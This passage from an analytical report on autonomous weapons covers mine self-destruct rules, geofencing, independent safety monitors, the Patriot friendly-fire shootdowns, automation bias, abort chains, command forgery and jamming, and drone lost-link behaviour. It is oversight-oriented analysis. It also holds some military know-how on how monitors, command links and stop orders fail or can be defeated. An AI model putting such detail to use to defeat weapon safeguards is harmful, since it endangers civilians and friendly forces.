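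The convention set much weaker limits on anchored mines that stay in place. States only had to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. States without suitable mines could keep using their old ones while they converted them "as soon as possible", and none of the rules applied unless every country in the war had joined the convention. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, the convention has never strictly applied in any war. It also leaves out influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it, though it did shape the customary law on sea mines. The convention is a good precedent for wording a limit but offers hardly any evidence that such a limit holds in war.

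*Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the convention under which the current talks on autonomous weapons are held, distinguishes three ways a land mine can automatically become inoperable. Self-destruction blows the mine up. Self-neutralisation uses a built-in mechanism to make it inoperable without destroying it. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable through the "irreversible exhaustion of a component, for example, a battery". The protocol's technical annex sets the permitted failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. At most 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If 10 per cent do fail to self-destruct, self-deactivation must disable at least 99 of every 100 of those mines to meet the second limit.

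Soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand may do without these mechanisms if they fence, mark and monitor the area and clear it before they leave. The treaty therefore allows control over the place to substitute for control over time. It requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation for scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible". The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* page lists 106 parties. States could delay compliance for older mines, and the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank records a 2004 declaration by Belarus under this provision.

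It is hard to establish whether the mechanisms worked in war. American forces used about 118,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War, all of them self-destructing, according to *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, published by POGO, a Washington watchdog group. For that many mines, the 1996 treaty limits would allow up to 11,800 to remain intact after a month and up to 118 to still work after four months. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) found that the mines' effect in the war was unknown, and cited concerns in Pentagon reports about mines endangering and slowing down American troops. The Department of Defense objected that a draft of the GAO report had confused mines with other unexploded munitions, making the mines look less reliable than they were.

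Factory tests of those other munitions may reveal little about their reliability in war. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reports that acceptance tests indicated about 97 per cent reliability for the bomblets in artillery shells, but the Army kept no data on how many failed in the war. Rockets at −25°F (−32°C) had a failure rate of 23 per cent in their test. This result was a poor guide to their performance in the desert, and the Army had not repeated the test at desert temperatures.

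A mine that self-destructs on schedule may still be active when friendly troops reach it. Gator mines, which aircraft drop, self-destruct at pre-set times. Human Rights Watch quotes a 1991 warning to American troops that, because they were advancing so quickly, they could run into Gator minefields that were still active. The self-destruct times had been chosen in the expectation of a slower advance.

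### What makes a weapon stop

A mine needs only a timer to enforce its time limit, but a flying munition confined to an area must also track its position. Most do this with satellite signals, which are so faint near the ground that a jammer can drown them out. The munition can then estimate its position from its own movements, but small errors add up during the flight. A circular search area of 5 square kilometres has a radius of 1.26 kilometres, so an error of 1 kilometre could put the munition over the next village while its software calculates that it is well inside the limit. Counterfeit signals can cause the same error without any sign of a fault. Engineers can leave a safety margin inside the boundary, as they can around a hospital, but a margin of 1 kilometre would shrink this search area to a circle about 500 metres across.

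Timers are more robust because a clock needs no outside signal. They can still fail if an operator enters 90 minutes as nine hours, or if a computer restarts in flight and begins the count again. What the weapon does when time runs out also matters. Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, self-destructing and returning to a set area as possible responses when a weapon leaves its limits or malfunctions. A munition that explodes in the air may drop fragments on people below, and one that returns could lead the enemy to its launch site. The safest design is probably a warhead that needs a continuous electrical signal to stay armed, so that a failed timer disarms it, much as a flat battery disarms a battery-powered mine.

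An independent safety monitor is a small, separate computer that checks the time and position and can cut the firing circuit. It doesn't need to recognise a lorry or weigh civilian harm, so it is far simpler and much easier to verify than Arkin's ethical governor. It can block an attack outside the time and position limits even if the targeting software fails badly, but it won't block a wrongful attack within them.

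A monitor that blocks attacks outside the limits is useful only to the extent that it fails independently of the main computer. If each lets such an attack through once in 1,000 flights, for unrelated reasons, both will do so on the same flight once in a million. If both rely on one satellite receiver that an enemy deceives once in 1,000 flights, the combined rate is at least one in 1,000. A wrong coordinate in a shared boundary file would also affect both. A good monitor would have its own clock, power supply and means of navigation, and a second person would enter its limits. These measures add weight and cost to a munition that armies want to buy by the thousand. Crews may also switch off a monitor that has blocked too many valid attacks.

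### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

Limits on target, area and duration take little away from some autonomous weapons. Defensive guns are valuable because they react within seconds, and a ship's gun keeps almost all of that value if it can fire only at fast objects approaching the ship. A drone that takes over from its pilot for the last kilometre because of jamming also loses little from a limit of one kilometre. In 2019 the ICRC cited a count of 49 existing weapons that met its definition of autonomous. It found that most such weapons were immobile and used their autonomous modes only for limited periods, and armed forces evidently thought them worth having. Armed forces could still object that they want autonomy for targets they can't locate in advance, and that a weapon confined to a small, well-observed area for a few minutes offers little that a piloted drone doesn't.

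For weapons that search, the objection is partly right. Suppose one true target lies at an unknown spot in 50 square kilometres of the quiet country described above, and the software always recognises it. A munition that searches the whole area has a 63 per cent chance of attacking the true target and a 37 per cent chance of attacking a false one. A munition limited to 5 square kilometres has a one-in-ten chance of being in the right place. Its chance of attacking the true target is 9.5 per cent, and its chance of attacking a false one is 9 per cent. Wrongful attacks are much rarer, but there is now nearly one for every hit, compared with little more than one for every two hits before. If the commander knows nothing more about the target, shrinking the area mostly amounts to using the weapon less.

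The result is very different if the commander has some idea where the target is. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, analyse a munition that starts at the target's estimated position and spirals outwards. In their example, taking their unit of distance as a kilometre, the estimate is usually within a kilometre of the target, and there are five false targets per square kilometre. If the munition searches out to 5 kilometres, the best setting lets it attack fairly readily, which gives a 61.5 per cent chance of attacking the true target and a 38.5 per cent chance of attacking a false one. If the commander will accept at most a 20 per cent chance of attacking a false target, and the munition must still search out to 5 kilometres with a fixed threshold for attack, that threshold has to be so strict that the chance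 of hitting the true target falls below 6 per cent.

If the search stops at 1 kilometre and the threshold is set so that the software recognises 70 per cent of true targets, the formulas of Kish and colleagues give a 54 per cent chance of attacking the true target and a 19 per cent chance of attacking a false one. The munition searches 3 square kilometres instead of 79. The risk of a wrongful attack halves, while the chance of success falls by less than 8 percentage points. When Kish and colleagues let the threshold vary during the flight, the best solution also switched the sensor off partway through, and it did so earlier when they allowed fewer wrongful attacks.

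Tight limits therefore reduce a weapon's usefulness most when the attacker knows least about where the targets are, as in a long hunt for mobile launchers across a whole province. Armies may well consider this the most valuable use of a searching weapon. It is also the use for which the model predicts the most wrongful attacks, and nobody can keep the estimate of r up to date during such a hunt. A force that wants to hunt this way has to do more reconnaissance, accept more wrongful attacks, or keep some way of changing the weapon's orders after launch. It will also be tempted to widen the limits when a search finds nothing, since operators can change them on most of these weapons before the next flight.

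## Supervising the weapon and overriding it

An operator who watches an autonomous weapon and can cancel its attacks may be able to correct for what people failed to foresee when they set its limits. For example, if a closed bridge sends traffic into the search area, an operator with a live picture can call off the attack. Armed forces have supervised air defence weapons this way for decades, so most of the evidence comes from air defence.

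### What an override requires

A stop button gives the operator control over an attack only if several conditions hold at once. The operator needs information that could reveal a mistake, enough understanding of the software to know when to distrust it, time to act, and the authority to act without first asking a superior. The command also has to do what the operator thinks it does. If one condition fails, the others may help very little. For example, an operator who has a full minute to decide but sees only a symbol marked "missile" cannot tell if the symbol is wrong.

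Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, propose a similar list after studying air defence accidents. They want international law to require that operators understand the situation around them and how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, and that they can scrutinise those decisions instead of over-trusting the system. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. Operators need time to scrutinise a decision, though the list does not include time as a separate item.

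### A time budget

Suppose a missile flies at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, and a ship's radar detects it 20 kilometres away. It will arrive in about 29 seconds, but the operator gets only part of that time. With illustrative figures for the rest, say the ship has to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres out. The missile reaches that distance after 22 seconds. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second needs 5 seconds to get there, so it has to leave within 17 seconds of detection. If the software takes 5 seconds to track and classify the missile, and the display and the firing command take another 2, the operator has 10 seconds left:

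time for the operator = (D − d)/v − d/u − 7

Here D is the missile's distance when it is detected, d is the distance at which the interceptor must hit it, v is the missile's speed, and u is the interceptor's speed.

| Missile's speed | Detected at | Reaches 5 km after | Left for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 20 km | 50 s | 38 s |
| 680 m/s | 40 km | 51 s | 39 s |
| 680 m/s | 20 km | 22 s | 10 s |
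| 680 m/s | 10 km | 7 s | None |

In the last case, the interceptor would have to launch before the software had finished classifying the missile, so the ship could only let the missile come closer and use a gun such as the Phalanx.

People can press a button within ten seconds, but they often need longer than that to work out what an automatic system is doing. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when a self-driving car asked them to. With no emergency, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Trained air defence operators under attack would probably be faster, but they have to judge whether the software is right, while the drivers only had to return to a familiar task.

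The budget is also based on the weapon waiting until the last moment to fire. If the software fires as soon as it has classified the missile, the interceptor meets the missile about 10 seconds later, and the operator has perhaps 8 seconds to abort the interceptor in flight. Commanders have good reason to fire early, since it may leave time for a second shot if the first misses. But waiting provides more evidence about what the target is.

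### The Tornado

The Patriot is the US Army's main air defence missile system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the system for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of its crews after the events of 2003.

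During the invasion of Iraq that year, the Patriot batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars much as the Harpy does.

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but received no answer. The crew launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

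The British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF answer. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they drew on the many types available worldwide. The descending Tornado met these criteria, and the software applied them correctly. The inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

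The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for an additional, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

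Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than 10 seconds. Neither explains how the time was measured. In a minute, the crew could have called the neighbouring battery or waited, since the board believed that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. They could have done very little in less than 10 seconds. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules.

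### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any further launch. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to "Bring your launchers to ready". The director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. Near the missile's reported position, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant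 Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a summary by Central Command that differs on two points. In the summary, a battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also took the aircraft for a missile and decided that it was the target. This agreement made the operators at all three places more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The launch order in the summary may be the order to make the launchers ready. The summary does not explain how the aircraft was mistaken for a missile.

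In both versions, the human step was not an independent check. Hawley describes a safety measure that turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. In Central Command's version, the operators took a shared error for confirmation. Agreement from a similar radar running similar software is much weaker evidence than it seems, because similar systems tend to make the same mistakes, just as two munitions tend to mistake the same lorry for a launcher.

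### What the software did and what the crews could have done

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Classified a descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile | Reported a ballistic missile and, in Hawley's account, fired once a launcher was ready |
| What people could have done | Waited for the flight path to change, or asked the neighbouring battery | Left the launchers on standby, switched off automatic mode, or aborted the interceptor in flight |
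| What made that unlikely | Training to fire early, and a poor picture of the airspace | Confusion about the mode, and apparent confirmation from a second battery |

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and based on hindsight, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that it would not discipline anyone.

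That training had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Army's investigators criticised its reliance on "rote drills". Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley reported in 2007 that this knowledge never reached the training courses. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge of engagements had for 12 years trained mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

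The Defense Science Board also thought the system's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack but did not suit this war, in which the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. They stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the last one too. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 flights but 18 per cent of the 11 engagements American batteries carried out. The second figure is the relevant one for an operator looking at an alarm. A system can identify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of its alarms, because nearly all the aircraft are friendly.

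The Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army made changes, and crews learned to question the system's classifications. But in a later operational test with improved software, Hawley's team found that simulated losses of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" and that the test unit's training had again fallen short.

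### Why operators accept the machine's answer

Hawley's 2007 report names automation bias as one of the causes of the shootdowns. He defines it as over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor a system badly and follow its recommendations without thinking. An operator with this bias may miss a problem because the system has raised no alarm, or may act on a false alarm even though other evidence contradicts it.

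In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people miss events that a computer aid fails to point out, and whether they follow its wrong recommendations. They had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. The instruments were always correct. Half the students also had a computer aid that was usually, but not always, right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it noticed 59 per cent of those events, while students without an aid noticed 97 per cent. When the aid recommended something wrong, the students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

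Professionals are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator. When a false message reported an engine fire, every pilot who received it shut down the engine, even though the other engine instruments looked normal. An engine fire is an emergency, and on an aircraft with other engines, shutting down a healthy one is often less risky than ignoring a real fire. A Patriot crew facing a supposed anti-radiation missile made a similar calculation, but the harm from a false alarm fell on someone else.

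A larger experiment suggests that the bias depends on what people know about the technology. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, depending on their group. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of soldiers, a short course may lead operators to trust a weapon without teaching them when to doubt it.

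None of these experiments tested a weapon crew in combat, and the participants in the 2024 experiment were members of the public who were not under fire, so it is far from certain that the results apply to such crews. But people with no connection to the Army made the same kind of mistake as the Patriot crews, which makes it hard to blame the crews' behaviour on a few careless soldiers.

Boredom makes the bias worse. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the war, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to watch a system closely through long periods when nothing happens and then take over correctly within seconds. He believes better training helps, but he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for such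 a job.

### How the operator's part became smaller

The Patriot's ability to choose its own targets developed gradually rather than through a single Pentagon decision. Hawley traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a few mistaken launches would hardly have mattered, and there was little else at that altitude to hit. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly jets fly. When the Army introduced it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

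Later upgrades let the Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for an operator to control every step. Crews therefore used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army came away confident, and afterwards it assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. Each change had a military or administrative reason, but together they left operators less skilled when their job had become harder.

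Bode and Watts find a similar pattern in air defence systems, which at least 89 armed forces use. They catalogued 28 systems and examined in detail four that had been involved in accidents. As the machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, with what Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators have less to do from minute to minute but must understand more to intervene correctly. Bode and Watts also argue that decades of this practice have led governments to accept a small human role as normal without openly deciding that it is enough.

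Their evidence that the operator's role has shrunk is good, but it's harder to judge how often this causes harm, because they chose their detailed cases from systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. A fair count would include the many days on which supervised weapons made no such mistake. One possible counterexample is C-RAM, an American gun system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. At a meeting described in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a speaker said that the system constantly receives data on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out where it may fire. A commander decides when to activate it and can switch it off at any time. According to the speaker, nobody had reported an incident of collateral damage in 11 years.

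Other participants doubted that people would have enough time to intervene with a weapon that fast, and the only reply was that it operates for limited periods. If the speaker was right about C-RAM's good record, that record may therefore be due more to the flight data and the short operating times than to anyone's ability to stop the weapon mid-attack.

### When people misread correct data

Unlike the Patriot crews, who accepted a machine's error, the crew of the *Vincennes* misread largely correct data when they shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. The Navy's investigation found that it had been climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour, inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information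 on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Bode and Watts explain how the crew came to make this mistake. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit an American frigate, the *Stark*, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had then given captains more freedom to fire. The airliner did not answer warnings, probably because its pilot was not listening on those channels. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar.

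The ship's combat system, Aegis, also contributed. It first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then automatically changed the number to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, without the captain knowing. Anyone who asked about 4474 after the change could have received the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which was descending. "Human error" is therefore an incomplete explanation, although a senior officer who checked the display would have seen that the airliner was climbing.

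The frigate *Sides* was nearby and had the same radar data. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. That decision supports human judgement as much as the decision on the *Vincennes* counts against it. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so there is no reason to assume it would have decided correctly by itself. A simple rule against firing at climbing aircraft would have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, which was descending to land.

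In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176 people. An Iranian commander said the crew had mistaken it for a cruise missile. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the data and could not reach their superiors. Bode and Watts think the weapon was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. Their account rests on press reports and Iranian statements, but if they are right, automation might have prevented this mistake.

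Soldiers on the ground can also shoot the wrong people even when every source of information agrees. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos, who led the American platoon, authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

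Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep making these decisions in close combat. In his view, software could have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but it cannot judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, including "structured airspace". The distinction is sensible, but the Patriot's mistakes in 2003 happened in the cluttered sky over Iraq and Kuwait. The 2009 incident also supports a narrower conclusion than Ramos draws. Human judgement failed because the reports were wrong, and a machine with the same reports might have failed too.

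### A veto without better information

If an operator sees only the software's conclusion and has just enough time to press a button, approving every engagement changes nothing. Rejecting some at random only reduces how often the weapon fires. If operators had vetoed one in ten of the 11 American Patriot engagements at random, they would on average have saved 0.2 friendly aircraft and let 0.9 ballistic missiles through. On average, 18 per cent of the remaining engagements would still have been wrongful attacks.

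To do better, an operator has to reject false alarms more often than real ones. Suppose a list of returning flights had allowed crews to recognise half of the false alarms while wrongly rejecting one real missile in 100. On average, they would have saved one of the two aircraft and let through 0.09 missiles. Such a list would help even an operator much slower than the computer, provided there was time to check it. But engineers could also give the list to the software, as they apparently did with C-RAM, which would remove that advantage. People remain useful for noticing facts that nobody thought to give the machine, but they need time and an independent source of information to do so.

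An operator who is neither faster nor better informed than the weapon can still influence what it does next. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders changed the state of the launchers within days, though the change did not work as intended. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force required Patriot batteries to get its permission before firing, and none fired again in that war. Hawley notes that asking permission would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile, and that luckily no more came. A less restrictive option is for the crew to switch to automatic mode only when it expects an attack. If false alarms are equally likely at any hour, using automatic mode for one hour a day avoids 23 out of 24 automatic launches at false targets, but the crew may react too slowly to a surprise attack.

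Supervision can also do harm. It can put operators in the "moral crumple zone", where they are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Bode and Watts observe that people at the bottom of the chain of command often end up there. If a commander treats an operator as a safeguard when the operator has no realistic chance to prevent an attack, the commander may also activate the weapon over a busier area, or for longer, than they would without an operator.

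## When the link is lost or the order to stop fails

An operator who spots a mistake in time can stop the attack only if the order reaches the weapon and the weapon carries it out. This is easiest when the operator and weapon are close together. An article in The Conversation explains that a warship's crew sit near their Phalanx gun, which has an abort button. A drone many kilometres away depends on a radio link. The article reports that Roger Carr, then chairman of the arms maker BAE Systems, wanted an "umbilical cord" between human and machine, but warns that this connection could break in combat.

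### The six steps of an abort

Suppose an operator has sent a drone to attack a military lorry on a farm, and a family walks up to the lorry while the drone is on its way. To save the family, the operator has to notice them, decide to cancel the attack and send the command. The drone then has to receive the command, authenticate it (check that it comes from the operator) and turn away. All this has to happen before the drone is too close to avoid hitting the lorry.

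The operator may be too slow, or may trust the software too much, as the Patriot crews did. Even an alert operator may see nothing wrong, because the video often travels over the same link as the commands and can freeze just as the family appears. An operator controlling ten drones may send the command to the wrong one. A hill or a jammer may block the signal. The drone may reject a genuine command because somebody loaded yesterday's codes. It may also accept the command but keep diving, if its programmers never wrote a way to abort the final part of the dive.

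If each of the six steps works 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole abort succeeds about 74 per cent of the time (0.95^6). Making one step perfect raises this only to 77 per cent. These figures are averages, and the chance of success varies widely from place to place. Near a strong jammer, the operator may lose both the picture and the means of sending a command, and the chance of a successful abort may be close to zero.

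### What an open channel offers the enemy

An enemy who can forge commands could call off an attack with a false stop command or turn the weapon against its owners with a false target. Engineers can guard against this by having the operator's transmitter attach to every command a code calculated from the command and a secret key. The weapon holds the same key, repeats the calculation and ignores any command whose code doesn't match. Each command also needs a running number, because otherwise an enemy could record a genuine stop command and replay it the next day.

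The protection is strong as long as the key stays secret. An enemy may find it in a captured control station or in a drone that crashed without exploding. Strict checks can also block the owners' own commands, for instance if a replacement station takes over and the weapon doesn't have that station's key. The Department of Defense directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm unauthorised people could do by interfering with a weapon.

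Designers can reduce the harm from forged commands by building a weapon that accepts only one command after launch, the command to stop. A forged command then wastes a munition but can't give it a new target. Some armies may still prefer no command channel at all, since an enemy who learned to forge the stop command could use it as a defence.

Jamming is much easier than forgery because it needs no key. The jammer only has to be stronger than the operator at the drone's receiver. In open air, the strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance, so

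jammer's signal / operator's signal = (Pj / Po) × (do / dj)²

Here Pj and Po are the power of the jammer's and the operator's transmitters, and dj and do are their distances from the drone. If both transmit with equal power, but the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 1 kilometre from it, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency help the operator. But an attacking drone flies away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers, so its link tends to be worst just before it strikes.

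### How jamming moved targeting onto the drone

In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. *Defining Autonomy* describes the drones' link to the operator as a critical weakness they all share. If the link fails, a drone without onboard guidance drifts off course or crashes, so manufacturers have given software control of the last part of the flight.

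*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that in June 2026 pilots still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final approach. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The software stores the vehicle's appearance, finds it again in each new camera image and steers towards it. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes a related method. The drone compares camera images with examples that people uploaded earlier, and adjusts its engines or control surfaces to fly at the match.

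A drone whose pilot has marked a vehicle for it to attack is only semi-autonomous, because the pilot has chosen the individual target and, within narrow limits, the place and time of the attack. The drone also flies without a pilot only briefly. At an illustrative speed of 90 kilometres an hour, it covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. But if jamming cuts the link during those 20 seconds, nobody can call the drone off, even if the pilot has a change of mind. Jamming used to give people near the target a chance to escape, but this kind of drone can complete its attack without the link.

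Another expert interviewed by UNN describes a more autonomous drone, which the operator guides to the target's area and which searches for and identifies the target by itself if contact fails. In that case the operator has chosen an area and a kind of target, much as with the Harpy. This expert thinks it is too early for fully autonomous weapons, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

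It is hard to find out how often either kind is used. In the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators still selected the final target groups. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes in 2026. The figure comes from Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence technology accelerator. Both want more of these drones at the front, but they are also best placed to count the strikes, so the rise is probably real. However, "AI-guided" could cover drones that follow a marked vehicle as well as drones that search for their own targets.

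The ministry and Brave1 also supplied the best recent accuracy figures, from a trial described in LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving target more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A company passed if its drone hit the target at least twice in three attempts. Six of the seven companies passed, and Brave1 recommended their systems for purchase.

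This is a fairly easy test to pass. If a drone hits with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least two hits in three is

3p² − 2p³.

A drone that hits half the time therefore has an even chance of passing. If all seven systems were equally good, six passes would fit a hit rate of about 76 per cent, but with at most 21 flights the true rate could be much higher or lower. The trial shows that the drones can hit a moving vehicle. LB.ua's account mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles, so the trial provides very little evidence about whether the drones would pick the right one.

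The ministry told the Ukrainian public that a human makes the decision to use force. This is clearly true if the pilot marks the vehicle, but if the drone searches an area, it is true only in the sense that somebody decided to send it. Ukraine's forces use more than 70 types of AI and machine-vision system to attack targets, according to LB.ua, so both kinds of drone may be in use.

CSIS is inconsistent about how far this has gone. It states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that receives a goal and works out everything else itself. Later it states that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The first statement may use a stricter standard that even Russia's V2U does not meet. Outside the war, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration in which a Swedish drone acted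 as an autonomous weapon, selecting and bombing a target within limits that people had drawn on a map.

### What the weapon does when nobody answers

Lost-link behaviour is what engineers have programmed a weapon or aircraft to do when communication with its operator fails. There are five main options.

| Behaviour | Main advantage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Saves the aircraft, and may restore contact on the way | Faulty navigation sends it elsewhere, or the enemy follows it home |
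| Loiter | Gives the link time to recover | Fuel runs out, or the enemy shoots it down |
| Land | Ends the flight under some control | It comes down among people or in enemy hands |
| Self-destruct | Keeps the technology from the enemy | Fragments fall on people below |
| Continue the attack | Jamming doesn't save the target | Nobody can cancel the attack |

The manufacturer decides which of these the machine can do, the armed force decides which of them its units may use, and the crew or planning staff typically enter the settings before take-off. Like a timer, lost-link behaviour is a limit that people set in advance, and the operator can't change it once the link is lost. Yet it can remain vague for a long time. The article in The Conversation could not establish whether Taranis, BAE's experimental stealth aircraft, would loiter or return if it lost its satellite link, or what it would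 do if somebody attacked it.

Somebody also has to decide how long the link must be lost before the program starts. With a limit of two seconds, brief interruptions will trigger the program, but with a limit of two minutes, a drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres before it reacts.

An automatic response to a lost link can be sensible in one situation and dangerous in another. In September 2020 a Reaper, a large remotely piloted American aircraft, had just landed in Kuwait and was still rolling along the runway when another crew tried to launch a second Reaper on the same radio frequency. The signals interfered, and the first aircraft stopped receiving commands. Following its lost-link procedure, it went to full power and tried to take off again, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*. Full power may well be the right response for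 an aircraft in flight, but this one left the runway and was wrecked, at a cost of about $42 million. Nobody was hurt. The investigators blamed the other crew's use of the frequency and the position of the two aircraft's equipment, and no enemy was involved.

The most important choice for an armed drone on its way to a target is whether it should carry on or stop when the link is lost. Suppose that the operator would want to cancel 10 of 100 attacks, and that the link fails in 40 per cent of all cases. If the drones carry on, about 4 attacks go ahead that the operator would have cancelled. Stopping prevents those 4 attacks, but also 36 proper ones. The force therefore gives up nine proper attacks for each wrongful one it avoids, whatever the failure rate of the link. Stopping is the better rule if a wrongful attack is more than nine times as bad as a missed target. A commander who thinks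 it is 99 times as bad, as in the earlier example, should clearly want the drones to stop.

If losing the link stops a drone's attack, jamming protects everything within the jammer's range, and the enemy has a reason to buy more jammers. Armies at war are therefore likely to choose drones that carry on without a link.

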